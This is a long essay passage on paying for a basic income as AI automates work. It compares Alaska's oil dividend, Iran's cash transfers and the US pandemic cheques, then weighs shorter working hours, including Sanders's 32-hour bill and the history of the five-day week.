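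Newly created money is closer to what the Kenyan villages received, but it would probably cause much more inflation in a rich economy near full capacity than the transfers did in Siaya. The central bank would also respond to a national payment, probably by raising interest rates if prices started rising, whereas Kenya's had no reason to react to transfers worth less than 0.1% of national output. The Kenyan result would be more relevant if automation left many workers and machines idle and these could produce what recipients wanted to buy.

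The Kenyan payments were also a one-off, and businesses hardly increased their investment in response. A permanent payment would give businesses more reason to expand, which could hold prices down in the long run unless workers cut their hours enough to offset the expansion.

The American trial did not test a tax on wages, which would probably reduce work further. At the 50% rate in Widerquist and Rossbach's plan, a household that earned 28 cents less for each dollar of cash it received would also pay 14 cents less tax, and the government would have to raise that money elsewhere.

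A thousand recipients spread across two large regions are too few to noticeably raise demand for workers. Such demand could offset a fall in the hours recipients choose to work. In Kenya, by contrast, the transfers raised other people's wages, and recipients did not work significantly less. A payment to a whole population would include both effects, which may be why economists found no fall in overall employment in Alaska, where every eligible resident receives a yearly dividend.

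## Payments to whole populations: Alaska, Iran and the pandemic cheques

Alaska's dividend reaches more than 600,000 people, enough to affect employers and shops across the state. Iran's cash transfers and the US government's pandemic cheques went to far more people. None of these governments set out to run an experiment, so economists have to estimate what would have happened without the payments.

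### Alaska's dividend from invested oil money

In the 1970s, oil from the North Slope brought Alaska a windfall of nearly $900 million, which legislators quickly spent. Voters then created the Permanent Fund to save part of the oil revenue. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into the fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend. The profits go into a separate earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority vote.

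The state may draw up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, according to *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* by the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), which manages the money. The average covers five earlier financial years, so one bad year in the markets has a limited effect. For the year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion, which allows a draw of $4.0 billion.

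Every adult and child who has lived in Alaska for at least a year can claim an equal dividend. It reached a record $3,284 in 2022 and fell to $1,702 in 2024, according to the Juneau Empire's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. In 2025 it was $1,000. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation, according to Sabbatini (2026) in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, so it bought less than the $331 that Alaskans received in 1984.

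The dividend shrank even as the fund grew. APFC (2026) valued the fund at $91.9 billion in June. Until 2016 a formula tied the dividend to the fund's returns over the previous five years. The governor then abandoned it, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that Alaska did not have to pay the full amount, the Juneau Independent reported. Since 2018 the fund's earnings have also paid for public services, and now supply about two-thirds of the state's general revenue. The old formula would have paid about $3,650 a person in 2026, at a cost of $2.4 billion. According to the Juneau Independent, a $1,000 dividend costs $674 million, leaving much more for schools and other services.

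A generous dividend needs a lot of capital. Alaska's fund holds about $136,000 for each recipient. If the state paid the whole 5% draw to recipients instead of spending some of it on services, each would get about $5,900 a year, about half of a basic income of $1,000 a month. At the same rate of withdrawal, paying every American $1,000 a month would require a fund of about $82 trillion, nearly three times the country's annual output.

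### Work and prices in Alaska

Almost everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with a "synthetic Alaska". This was a combination of several other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, weighted to resemble Alaska in the five years before the dividend began.

From 1982 to 2014, the share of people in work was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in the comparison group. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%, with the largest rise among married women. Employed Alaskans worked about 0.8 hours a week less, though that difference may be due to chance. Some people may have moved from full-time to part-time work, and others taken a part-time job instead of not working.

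The average family received about $3,900 a year. Jones and Marinescu calculated from the behaviour of lottery winners that this much unearned income should have reduced employment by 1.7 percentage points. They think that recipients' spending created jobs that offset the reduction. They found signs of people working less in industries that sell to the rest of the country, but almost no such signs in industries that sell to Alaskans, which supports this explanation.

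Their explanation is plausible, but the main estimate is too imprecise to confirm it. The effect on employment could be anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3.3, which includes the full 1.7-point fall. Feinberg and Kuehn used differences in dividends across years and family sizes, and found that larger payments reduced hours worked. Their method does not capture jobs created by spending across the whole state, so both results can be right.

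Jones and Marinescu (2022) were less able to measure the dividend's effect on prices in *Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation*. Dividends equal about 7% of Alaska's labour income, and inflation there from 1982 to 2015 averaged 0.2 percentage points a year more than in the comparison states, with a plausible range from 0.5 points less to 1 point more. If real, a difference of 0.2 points a year would add about 6% to prices over thirty years. But inflation was changing fast around 1982, and no combination of states closely matched Alaska's earlier inflation.

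Alaskan prices rose unusually fast in the first five years of the dividend. Prices of nationally traded goods seemed to rise more than those of local services. Extra local spending should have had the opposite effect, so something else may have been responsible. *Price Effects of Universal Basic Income* compared consumer prices in Anchorage with those in other American cities and found no meaningful difference. According to the Alaska Department of Labor, urban inflation fell from 8.1% in 2022 to 1.5% in 2023, the year after the record dividend.

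Alaska has two advantages that a whole country might lack. The fund earns most of its money from investments outside the state, so residents do not have to cut their spending to finance the dividend. When residents want more goods, shops can order them from the rest of the United States without noticeably affecting prices there.

### Iran's cash in place of cheap fuel

Iran's government kept bread and energy cheap for decades, which helped rich households most because they used more fuel. In December 2010 it raised these prices two- to ninefold and began paying households about 455,000 rials (then a little over $40) a month for each member. The payments reached more than 70 million people and equalled 28% of median household income per person, according to *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018).

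Charging more for energy works much like a consumption tax, in that heavy users pay more than they get back while light users get back more than they pay. Net of higher energy bills, the payment was worth 44.3% of income to the poorest fifth of Iranians and 3.2% to the richest fifth. For a large majority, it more than covered the higher prices of bread and fuel.

The government had planned to spend only half of the savings on cash. According to Nikou and Glenn, another 30% was to go to industry, energy and public transport, and the Treasury was to keep 20%. But most of the money went to households, and the extra revenue did not cover the payments. The government borrowed the difference from the central bank, so newly created money paid for part of the programme.

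Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei tested the common belief in Iran that the money made poor people stop working. About 30% of households registered too late to receive the first three months of payments. During those months, working hours in these households changed no differently from those in households that already had the cash. They also compared households for which the payment was a large share of income with households for which it was a small share. They found no reduction in work. The few significant effects were increases, mainly among women and the self-employed.

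IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* suggests that women may have used the money for childcare or transport, and the self-employed to expand their businesses. One comparison covers only three months, which is a short test, especially for families who knew the cash was coming. The other covers a longer period, but American sanctions hit the economy in 2012 and may have affected rich and poor workers differently. Iran also funded the payments without a tax on wages, so the result is weak evidence about a basic income that depends on one.

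### How a fixed payment lost its value

The government left the payment almost unchanged for more than a decade while prices rose. Inflation was 27.3% in 2012 and 36.6% in 2013, so by 2013 the payment was worth 58% of its 2011 value in real terms (1 ÷ (1.273 × 1.366)). The table extends this calculation with the World Bank's annual rates from FRED's *Inflation, consumer prices for the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

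| Year | Inflation that year | Real value of the payment (2011 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 26.3% | 100 |
| 2013 | 36.6% | 58 |
| 2015 | 12.5% | 44 |
| 2017 | 8.0% | 38 |
| 2019 | 39.9% | 23 |
| 2021 | 43.4% | 12 |

In 2021, then, 455,000 rials bought what about 56,000 had bought ten years earlier. The government introduced larger payments in 2022.

Enami and Lustig (2018), in *The Wrecking Force of Inflation*, found that Iran's universal cash transfer initially reduced the share of people in poverty from 22.5% to 10.6%. Over the next five years prices rose by 136.5%, and the reduction in poverty shrank by about 40%. In rural areas the reduction halved, from 21.9 percentage points to 11.0. Enami and Lustig concluded that, without a bigger budget, Iran could restore the original effect only by limiting payments to the poorest 40% of the population.

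The payment explains at most part of this inflation. In 2011, before the sanctions tightened, inflation rose from 10.1% to 26.3%. If the reform caused the whole increase, it raised prices that year by about 15%, whereas prices rose more than eightfold over the next ten years. Some of the 15% came directly from higher bread and fuel prices rather than from households spending the cash.

Later inflation also appears to have had mostly other causes. Sanctions cut oil exports in 2012, the currency collapsed, and imports became expensive. By 2016 and 2017 inflation had fallen to 7% or 8%, although the payments continued. It returned to about 40% in 2019, after the United States had restored its sanctions. By then the payment was worth less than a quarter of its original value, so it is unlikely to have caused the increase.

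The effects of money creation are harder to separate from those of the payment, because the central bank lent the government newly created money to fund part of it. Those early loans could have kept pushing up prices after 2011, but nobody can say precisely how much without knowing whether the government would otherwise have borrowed the same amount for something else.

### America's pandemic cheques

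The United States sent three rounds of cheques in about a year. The first, from April 2020, paid up to $1,200 per adult and $500 per child. The second, around the new year, paid up to $600 a person, and the third, from March 2021, paid up to $1,400 a person. A couple with two children and a middling income received $11,400 in total. The payments shrank for people on higher incomes, so they were not quite universal. The three rounds cost about $814 billion, between 3% and 4% of a year's national output.

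The US government borrowed the money for the pandemic cheques instead of raising taxes, and the Federal Reserve bought huge amounts of government debt with newly created money. The cheques were therefore much closer to being funded by new money than by taxes.

When the first cheques arrived, unemployment was close to 15%, which would normally mean plenty of spare capacity, but there was little where demand was growing. Households stuck at home were shifting their spending from services to goods such as exercise bikes and laptops. A cook from a closed restaurant could not make these goods, and the factories and ports that supplied them were struggling with closures and shortages.

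Nobody can isolate the cheques' effect on work, because they coincided with lockdowns, school closures and up to $600 a week in extra unemployment benefits. Economists know more about prices, though they disagree about what caused the inflation.

Jordà and colleagues (2022) compared the United States with other rich countries in *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. All had faced the pandemic and disrupted supply, but American households had received unusually large increases in disposable income. By the end of 2021, inflation excluding food and energy had passed 4% in the United States and reached an average of about 2.5% in the other countries. They used the relationship between income support and inflation to estimate that American support had added about 3 percentage points to inflation by then.

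This estimate covers all the support that households received, including the extra unemployment benefits, so the cheques account for only part of the 3 points. It also has a large margin of error. Jordà and colleagues warned that without the support, prices might have fallen and growth might have been weaker, which would have been harder to manage.

*What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2023) estimates how much each influence on prices contributed by running a model with and without it. In the model, wages depend on the number of vacancies per unemployed person and on expected inflation. Prices depend on wages, energy and food costs, and shortages, measured by Google searches for the word "shortage". Energy, food and shortages explained most of the inflation that began in 2021. Competition for workers contributed little at first, but its effect grew and was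 more persistent.

This does not clear the cheques of most of the blame. Suppose a household spends its cheque on a bicycle, the factory can't keep up with orders, and the shop raises its price. Jordà and colleagues would attribute the increase to government support, while Bernanke and Blanchard would attribute it to a shortage. Both would be correct, because extra orders and limited supply together caused the shortage. Bernanke and Blanchard themselves said that strong demand had helped to raise commodity prices.

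The two studies also explained different things. Jordà and colleagues asked why inflation was higher in the United States than elsewhere, so a worldwide rise in energy prices largely cancelled out of the comparison. Bernanke and Blanchard explained total American inflation up to early 2023, which included the jump in energy and food prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, so their breakdown gives worldwide shocks a larger role.

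If the 3-point estimate is right, inflation offset only part of what a typical family gained. A family of four earning $80,000 would need $2,400 more a year to make up for 3% higher prices. The $11,400 it received in cheques would cover that for almost five years, even if its pay never caught up. People who earned too much to qualify faced the same higher prices without the cheques.

### What it takes to keep a payment's value

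Iran's experience is a strong case for indexing the payment to prices, but indexation works only if the revenue that funds the payment rises too. The government set both the payment and energy prices in rials, so inflation reduced the real value of the payment and the revenue. If the government had used central-bank money to restore the payment's real value each year, the new money could have raised prices further and made the next increase larger.

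Iran now faces this choice again. In January 2026, after protests over the cost of living, it introduced a monthly credit of 1 million tomans (10 million rials) for every citizen to spend on certain goods. The credit was worth $7, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran rolls out $7 payments to quell affordability protests*. War with the United States and Israel began the next month, and by July prices were 83.9% higher than a year before, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's monthly inflation halves to 3.6% as annual rate hits 83.9%* (2026). At that rate, a fixed credit loses 46% of its purchasing power in a year.

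In July a member of parliament complained that the government had added dozens of products to the scheme, even mineral water in some places, instead of raising the credit, Radio Farda reported. By late October the government was preparing a larger credit, according to Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026). A coupon for fixed quantities of food would have kept its value automatically, but the government would have had to cover the rising cost.

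Alaska's old formula offered looser protection against inflation. It linked the dividend to investment returns, which tend to keep up with prices over long periods but can fall behind for years. The legislature could also override the formula, and did. Each year the legislature can choose to protect the fund itself from inflation by moving part of the earnings into the principal, but it did not approve a transfer in the latest financial year, when APFC estimated that $1.5 billion was needed.

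### The closest precedent for automation

| | Alaska | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Returns on invested oil royalties | Higher energy prices and central-bank loans | Government borrowing, with large central-bank purchases of debt |
| Spare capacity | Easy to bring in goods from other states | Limited, especially under sanctions | Idle workers but shortages of goods |
| Indexation | Linked to returns until 2016, then set by politicians | Fixed in rials for over a decade | None, since the payments were temporary |
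| Effect on prices | No clear effect | Part of the rise in 2011; later inflation mostly had other causes | Part of a rise of about 3 points due to all household support |

Alaska's dividend is the closest example of a payment funded by automation, because a public fund that owned shares in AI companies would also pay people every year from investment returns. The main difference is scale, because the value of a national dividend would depend much more than Alaska's on the country's own output. If automation had already raised that output, the new spending need not push up prices much.

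Direct Treasury payments like those Musk proposes could turn out more like the pandemic cheques if the government borrowed or created the money before output rose. Jones and Marinescu are cautious about drawing conclusions from that period because supply was unusually constrained and temporary payments may cause less inflation than permanent ones.

An automation fund might also run into the political problem Alaska had. Alaska cut the dividend after oil revenue fell and the state needed the fund's earnings for its budget. If AI reduced wages, a national government would lose income and payroll tax revenue, and it would be tempted to replace it with the fund's returns just when more people depended on the dividend.

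## The arguments for shorter hours instead of a basic income

Alaskans could do little when politicians cut their dividend, because they provide nothing in return that they could withhold. Employees have more power, since they can resign or strike if their employer cuts their pay. Much of the case for taking the gains from automation as shorter hours depends on this difference.

Less work could mean a shorter week or a longer retirement instead of unemployment, as the economist Alex Tabarrok told Lichtenberg (2026) in *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*. If an economy needs 40% less labour, either 40% of its workers can lose their jobs or everyone can work three days instead of five.

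### Keeping a job and the power that comes with it

In the toy economy, the business needs only 3,200 hours of work a week once productivity has risen by 25%. If the owner dismisses 20 of the 100 workers, the other 80 know that someone unemployed could replace them. If all 100 work 32 hours a week instead, nobody is unemployed, so the workers are better placed to demand a share of the next productivity gain.

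A basic income gives people a different kind of bargaining power, because they can turn down a bad job or stay on strike for longer. But a payment of $160 a week doesn't help much with either when the usual wage is $800.

Neither kind of power helps workers much if software can do the whole job, because a strike then costs the owner little. The argument for shorter hours is therefore most convincing while AI takes over part of the work and people are still needed for the rest. The argument is also partly circular, because shorter hours can preserve workers' bargaining power, but workers who have already lost it will struggle to win them. Early and Gordon's In These Times article *A 4-Day Work Week Sounds Great. How Do We Get One?* argues that workers need a strong labour movement to win a shorter week.

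Supporters of shorter hours also fear that a basic income would divide society into people who work and people who live on the workers' taxes. Sharing the work avoids that division among people of working age who can work. But about 150 million of the some 340 million people in the United States are workers. The rest include children, pensioners, carers and people too ill to work, and a shorter week helps them only indirectly, for example when a parent or partner is at home more. Any society that supports these people already transfers money from workers to non-workers.

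### Free time, prices and rents

A 32-hour week at full pay gives people no extra money to spend, so it does not push up prices if output stays the same. This is a clear advantage over a basic income funded by new money, but a much smaller one over a tax-funded payment.

The advantage disappears if hours fall faster than productivity rises. If hours fall by 20% and productivity rises by only 10%, output falls by 12%. If total spending stays the same, prices then rise by about 14%.

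Landlords cannot capture free time as easily as cash. Tenants who get Fridays off at the same pay have no extra money to bid for flats, and one person taking a day off does not leave less free time for others.

Employers, however, may take some of the free time back. Staff may have to answer messages on their day off, and *Some Welfare Economics of Working Time* (FitzRoy and Jin, 2021) notes that many British workers already have to accept unpaid overtime. An employer can also gradually recover the cost of shorter hours by freezing pay. After about seven and a half years of 3% inflation, a frozen wage has lost a fifth of its purchasing power, so the worker has borne the full cost of a cut from 40 hours to 32.

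### The lump-of-labour objection

The economist Dean Baker thinks shorter hours could prevent mass unemployment even if AI made workers vastly more productive. In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, Baker (2026) starts with 150 million Americans who each work 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total. If productivity rose by a third, he writes, they could produce the same output in 180 billion hours, or 1,200 each.

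That calculation is wrong, because a cut to 180 billion hours would require productivity to rise by half. A rise of a third reduces the total to 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker. Baker's conclusion still holds, since Germans already work only about 1,330 hours a year. With a 30-hour week, Americans could take seven weeks off a year instead of the 12 he suggests.

Baker holds output fixed, which exposes him to a common objection that economists call the "lump-of-labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. The amount of work depends on what labour costs and how much people want to buy.

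Suppose the firm in the toy economy cuts the week to 32 hours at full pay for its 100 workers, with no rise in productivity. To keep making 4,000 units, it would have to hire 25 more people, which would raise its wage bill from $80,000 to $100,000. It would then have to charge $30 a unit instead of $25 to make the same profit. But if customers still spend $100,000 in total, they would buy only 3,333 units at that price, and the firm would need only about four more workers instead of 25.

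If pay falls with hours, to $640 a week, 125 people cost the firm no more than 100 did before. The firm can keep its price at $25 and create all 25 jobs, but the original staff lose a fifth of their income. A government could make up the lost pay with a subsidy of $160 a week for each worker, partly funded by lower spending on unemployment benefits.

Work-sharing can therefore create or save jobs if the cost of an hour's labour rises no faster than output per hour, or if someone other than the employer covers the difference. The firm must also be able to find people with the right skills, and to recruit and train them at a low enough cost. The objection is weaker in a recession, when firms have too few customers to keep everyone busy. The amount of work is then nearly fixed for a while, and sharing it can prevent dismissals.

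Predictions that AI will cause mass unemployment often rely on the same assumption. If AI makes things cheaper and people buy much more of them, fewer jobs disappear and there is less need for work-sharing. Bill Gates had predicted that AI would take away jobs, and Baker replied that even a huge rise in productivity would not have to do so. Baker himself expects AI to have more modest effects.

### When whole occupations disappear

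In the toy economy, factory workers and carers could all work a shorter week only if some people changed jobs. The problem is worse if AI takes over a whole occupation, such as driving, because drivers then have no work left to share. Retraining them as nurses would take years, while a cash payment could reach them within weeks.

Full or near-full automation would leave almost no work to share, and Growiec and colleagues think some form of basic income may then become necessary. If every job shrank to four hours a week at full pay, the wage would in effect be a basic income paid through employers, but only to people with jobs. Anyone too young to have found a job before the change would have little chance of getting one, because nobody would willingly give one up.

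### Sanders's 32-hour bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced their Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act in September 2026. It would gradually lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 within four years of becoming law (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*). Employers could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change. They would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12.

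For a worker on $800 a week, the full-pay rule raises hourly pay from $20 to $25. If overtime pays time and a half on the new rate, each extra hour costs the employer $37.50. If an employer needs 160 hours of work a week, four people used to do it for $3,200. They now do 128 hours for the same money. To cover the other 32, the employer can hire a fifth person for $800 or pay the first four a total of $1,200 in overtime. The overtime rule encourages hiring, but hiring the fifth person still raises the employer's wage bill by 25%.

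Output per hour would have to grow by about 5.7% a year to absorb that increase over four years, before any pay rises. US productivity has typically grown by around 2% a year. Even an estimate popular with supporters implies a slower change. The sociologist Juliet Schor calculated that gains from AI could let 35 million American workers, or 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade.

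The bill is also a poor match for the likely gains from AI. It covers "non-exempt" employees, those entitled to overtime pay, who include many shop, warehouse and care workers. It leaves out many salaried managers and professionals, even though AI can speed up much of their desk work.

Sanders replies that workers have already earned shorter hours. Sataua cites figures from the Economic Policy Institute showing that productivity has risen by roughly 90% since 1979 and typical hourly pay by about 33%. If typical pay had kept up, it would now be 43% higher, more than enough to cover the bill's 25% increase. But that money now goes to shareholders and higher-paid employees, who would have to accept less, and a care home with thin profits has little of it to give back.

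In 2024, Sanders said that American workers were "over 400% more productive" than in the 1940s, according to The Guardian's *Vermont senator introduces four day workweek bill*. If so, eight hours of work could now produce what a 40-hour week did then. The Patriot Post (2024), a conservative site, objected that few Americans would accept 1940s living standards. That objection is fair, because people have already taken most of the gain as goods.

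The column also warned that shorter hours would make Americans poorer, citing average disposable household income of $34,375 in France and $51,147 in the United States. The French figure is a third lower, but the French work only about 17% fewer hours, so hours alone would explain roughly half the difference.

Some industries are already short of workers. A construction specialist interviewed for American University's *Future or Fiction* said that the industry needed more than 2 million new workers over three years. The specialist also worried that a four-day week could disrupt schools, medical appointments and Friday transport. Staff could take different days off, as they do in shops that open all week, but employers would need more staff to keep the same service. FitzRoy and Jin, who support a four-day week, acknowledge that part-time work can worsen shortages. Britain had 2.8 doctors per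 1,000 people when they wrote, compared with an average of 3.5 in rich countries.

### A tax that firms could avoid by sharing the gain

Scott Santens, a prominent American campaigner for basic income, would give companies a choice instead of setting one standard week. His *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (2026) builds on Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, in which firms automate too much because their rivals bear most of the lost sales. Companies would pay a tax on automation unless they shared the gain through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or a "Displacement Dividend" for the workers they replaced.

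Two of the exemptions fit the model well. A four-day week at full pay leaves workers with as much to spend as before, and payments to displaced workers replace part of their lost spending. Lower prices help customers but don't replace a dismissed worker's wage.

A company might still prefer to pay the tax. Suppose five people earn $1,000 a week each, and an AI system can do a fifth of their work for $300 a week. If the company dismisses one of them and pays a $300 tax, it saves $400 a week after paying for the AI. If it gives all five a 32-hour week at full pay, its payroll stays the same and it must also pay $300 for the AI. Raising the tax would not solve this, because a tax above $700 would make it cheaper not to use the AI. The four-day week would have to cover the AI's cost in some other way, for example by making staff less likely to leave. A 36-hour week might work better, since the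 company would produce 10% more and could pay for the AI by selling the extra output.

Santens would combine the tax with a move towards Medicare for All, which would give everyone public health insurance. This could make work-sharing cheaper. Many American employers buy health insurance for their staff, so five people on 32 hours cost more to insure than four on 40.

### What the DeepMind economists compare

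*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), from the DeepMind Institute at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, covers a wider range of responses. It evaluates eleven policies for an economy disrupted by artificial general intelligence, based on how each would affect people's welfare and their control over their lives, whether it would hold up in different scenarios, and how feasible it is.

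By these criteria, the main trade-off between time and cash is that a shorter week works poorly if little work is left to share, while a basic income would still work but leave recipients dependent on the government to keep paying it.

A Google DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated multi-agent method to assess 24 policies. It recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax. An automated ranking deserves limited weight, but if nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace, starting with cash makes sense because the payment can grow as jobs disappear.

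### Letting people choose their own hours

A law that shortened everyone's working week could help some workers and frustrate others, because people want different hours. FitzRoy and Jin report that about 3 million British workers, roughly a tenth of the total, would like shorter hours even for less pay, and that a similar number want more hours.

FitzRoy and Jin answer that people's wish for more money depends partly on what others earn. If one person works longer to afford a better car, the neighbours feel poorer and work longer too. Everyone ends up with less free time, and nobody has moved ahead of the others. A shared limit on hours could stop this, since people compare their free time with others' much less than they compare their possessions.

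But a tax could also stop it. Several of the studies that FitzRoy and Jin cite recommend taxing income or consumption to discourage overwork, and the revenue could fund a basic income. If those studies are right, part of the fall in hours in Daruich and Fernández's model is more beneficial than the model suggests, because the model leaves out the relief of having less to keep up with.

FitzRoy and Jin also model how much people would work if they could choose freely:

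share of available time worked = αβ ÷ (1 − α + αβ)

Here *α* is the weight people give to consumption rather than free time, and *β* is the share of national income that goes to wages. If *α* is 0.5 and wages fall from 75% of national income to 50%, the share of time worked falls from three-sevenths to a third, which would shorten a 40-hour week to about 31 hours. A general rise in productivity that leaves *β* unchanged has no effect on hours.

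In several rich countries the wage share has fallen while full-time hours have barely changed. FitzRoy and Jin blame rigid conventions and conclude that governments may have to intervene. But in their own model, people work less as *β* falls because they receive more income from capital, while someone who lives entirely on wages keeps working half of the available time, whatever the wage. Hours may therefore have stayed long partly because most workers own little capital. A basic income funded by taxes on capital could let them work less.

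Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher who helped found BIEN, has long presented basic income as a flexible form of job-sharing. With a basic income, people who work too much can afford to cut their hours or take a break, which frees work for others who want it. He also regards good jobs as scarce assets and thinks it is fair to tax the people who hold them to pay everyone an income.

Cash alone may not give people the hours they want. In the OpenResearch trial, the reduction in work came mostly from recipients being out of a job rather than working a shorter week. FitzRoy and Jin therefore want employees to have a right to flexible hours as well. They point to the Netherlands, where more than a quarter of workers in highly skilled occupations work part-time, over twice the average for rich countries. But most Dutch part-timers are women, so individual choice can leave the division of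 paid work and care unequal.

FitzRoy and Jin would combine a standard four-day week with a basic income of about £8,000 a year per adult. They calculate that a British worker on the 2021 minimum wage who lost a day's pay each week would earn about £3,000 less a year. Ending tax allowances to help fund the basic income would cost the same worker around £4,000. The worker would still gain about £1,000 a year, or less if the basic income replaced existing benefits. Under their proposal, employers pay only for the hours worked and the basic income makes up the difference, so the two policies do not both rely on the same productivity gain.

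## How the five-day week came about and why hours stopped falling

The move from a six-day to a five-day week is the main precedent for a four-day week. Most Americans made it between about 1920 and 1940, and over the longer run their real pay rose as their hours fell. Output per hour has more than quadrupled since 1950, yet the standard American week is still 40 hours.

### Early adopters and Ford

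In 1890 the typical American factory worker put in ten hours a day, six days a week, according to PBS's *Work Hours*. Unions at first concentrated on shortening the day. Strikes led by the carpenters won the eight-hour day for nearly 100,000 workers in 1890, and most of manufacturing had it by 1919, writes the economic historian Robert Whaples.

In the 1920s the pressure for shorter hours shifted to getting Saturdays off, particularly in industries where most workers were Jewish and Saturday was their Sabbath. Whaples counts 32 large establishments with a five-day week by 1920 and at least 262 by 1927. Ford, which announced the change for all its American plants in September 1926, employed more than half of the roughly 400,000 Americans who then worked five days a week.

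Ford had first announced the five-day week in 1922, when it kept its minimum wage at $6 a day. A worker would earn $30 a week, according to Literary Digest's *Henry Ford's Five-Day Week* (1922). Newspapers disagreed about whether the men had been working six days or five and a half, so the cut in weekly pay was either a sixth or about 9%. Library of Congress' *40 Hours, 5 Days* (2024) quotes the company's president, Edsel Ford, as saying that the change would mean work for 3,000 more men. The plan was a form of work-sharing funded by the existing workers' lower weekly pay.

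Reports conflict on what happened to Ford workers' pay in 1926. *The Day Week*, a press cable from New York, said Ford would pay at least as much for five days as for six. *Another Ford Fallacy*, an editorial in a Utah newspaper, replied that the plants had already worked five days for about six months, and that only a small percentage of employees had received rises, all of them slight. Another editorial, *How Much Speed?*, said Ford did not intend to pay six days' wages unless production increased. According to the Auckland Star's *Ford's Plan* (1928), the company still described its policy as a five-day week with six days' pay. These accounts are compatible if Ford raised daily pay gradually as its workers produced more.

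Ford's weekly wage of $36 now covered 40 hours instead of 48, so output per hour had to rise by 20% to keep the labour cost of a car unchanged. Ford could speed up its assembly lines, and in 1922 the *New York Herald* predicted that the company would make as many cars in the shorter week as before. The *Herald* doubted that other employers could do the same. Many of them argued that cutting hours stopped paying for itself once the week was down to about 48 hours.

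### The Depression and the thirty-hour bill

Unemployment shortened the week much faster than Ford's example did. Average weekly hours in manufacturing fell from 48 in 1929 to 34 in 1934, according to the Historical Statistics of the United States. Official schedules hardly changed at first. Between 1929 and 1932, full-time hours in one set of factories fell from 49.6 to 47.9, while the hours people actually worked fell from 48.3 to 34.8. Employers had put their staff on short time because they had too few orders, and a recovery could have brought the old hours back.

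President Hoover's commission on work-sharing estimated that shorter hours had saved three to five million jobs. The American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, went further and called for a compulsory 30-hour week. In 1933, in the first weeks of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Senate voted 53 to 30 to pass a 30-hour bill by Hugo Black of Alabama.

Roosevelt supported the thirty-hour bill at first but soon backed away. He disliked a clause that would have banned imports made by people who worked more than 30 hours a week, and businesses persuaded him that the law could be disastrous. He chose the National Industrial Recovery Act instead, under which each industry drew up its own code. About half of the workers under these codes got a 40-hour week, and nearly 40% got a longer one. The historian Benjamin Hunnicutt argues that unions gave up the thirty-hour bill in return for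 the act's guarantee of collective bargaining, though most historians explain the act differently.

After the Supreme Court struck down the codes, Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act in 1938. Employers in the industries it covered had to pay time and a half for work beyond 44 hours a week in the first year, 42 in the second and 40 from then on. They could still demand longer weeks if they paid the overtime. The act set a minimum wage, but unlike Sanders's 32-hour bill, it did not require employers to maintain weekly pay when they cut hours.

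By then the average factory week was already below 40 hours, so the act did little to shorten it. Its main effect probably came after the war, when factory hours fell from their wartime level of about 44 back to about 40, the point at which employers by then had to pay overtime. Without the overtime rule, employers might have gone back to the 48-hour weeks of the 1920s.

### How much of the gain became free time

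Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, compiled figures on working hours in 14 countries from 1870 to 2000. The average American worker worked 2,900 hours a year in 1913 and 2,008 in 1950, a fall of 31%. Over the same years, output per hour rose about two and a half times, according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

At the 1950 level of productivity, a worker could have produced a 1913 income in about 1,160 hours a year, which would have freed 1,740 hours. Americans took about half of those hours, roughly 890, as time off. They worked the rest, so output per worker still rose by about 70%. The split is approximate because the figures for 1913 and 1950 come from different kinds of records.

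Over shorter periods, too, wages rose as hours fell. Between 1914 and 1919, real wages in manufacturing rose by more than 18% while the average week fell from 55.1 hours to 50.8. If the 18% refers to hourly pay, a week's wages still bought about 9% more in 1919 than in 1914.

More recently, Americans have made a very different choice, or had it made for them. Stella (2026), in *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?*, an essay by a software developer who works with the US national accounts, calculates that output per hour in American business rose two and a half times between 1973 and 2024. The gain is about the same as between 1913 and 1950, but none of it became free time for the population as a whole:

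| | 1913 to 1950 | 1973 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output per hour | about 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Hours needed for the old output | 40% of the old hours | 40% of the old hours |
| Hours actually worked | 69% of the old hours (per worker) | 110% of the old hours (per head of population) |

The last row somewhat overstates the contrast, because hours per head rise when more people have jobs, and many more women took paid work after 1973. Hours per worker did fall, but only by 3%, from 1,942 a year in 1973 to 1,878 in 2000, according to Huberman and Minns.

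### What shortened the week

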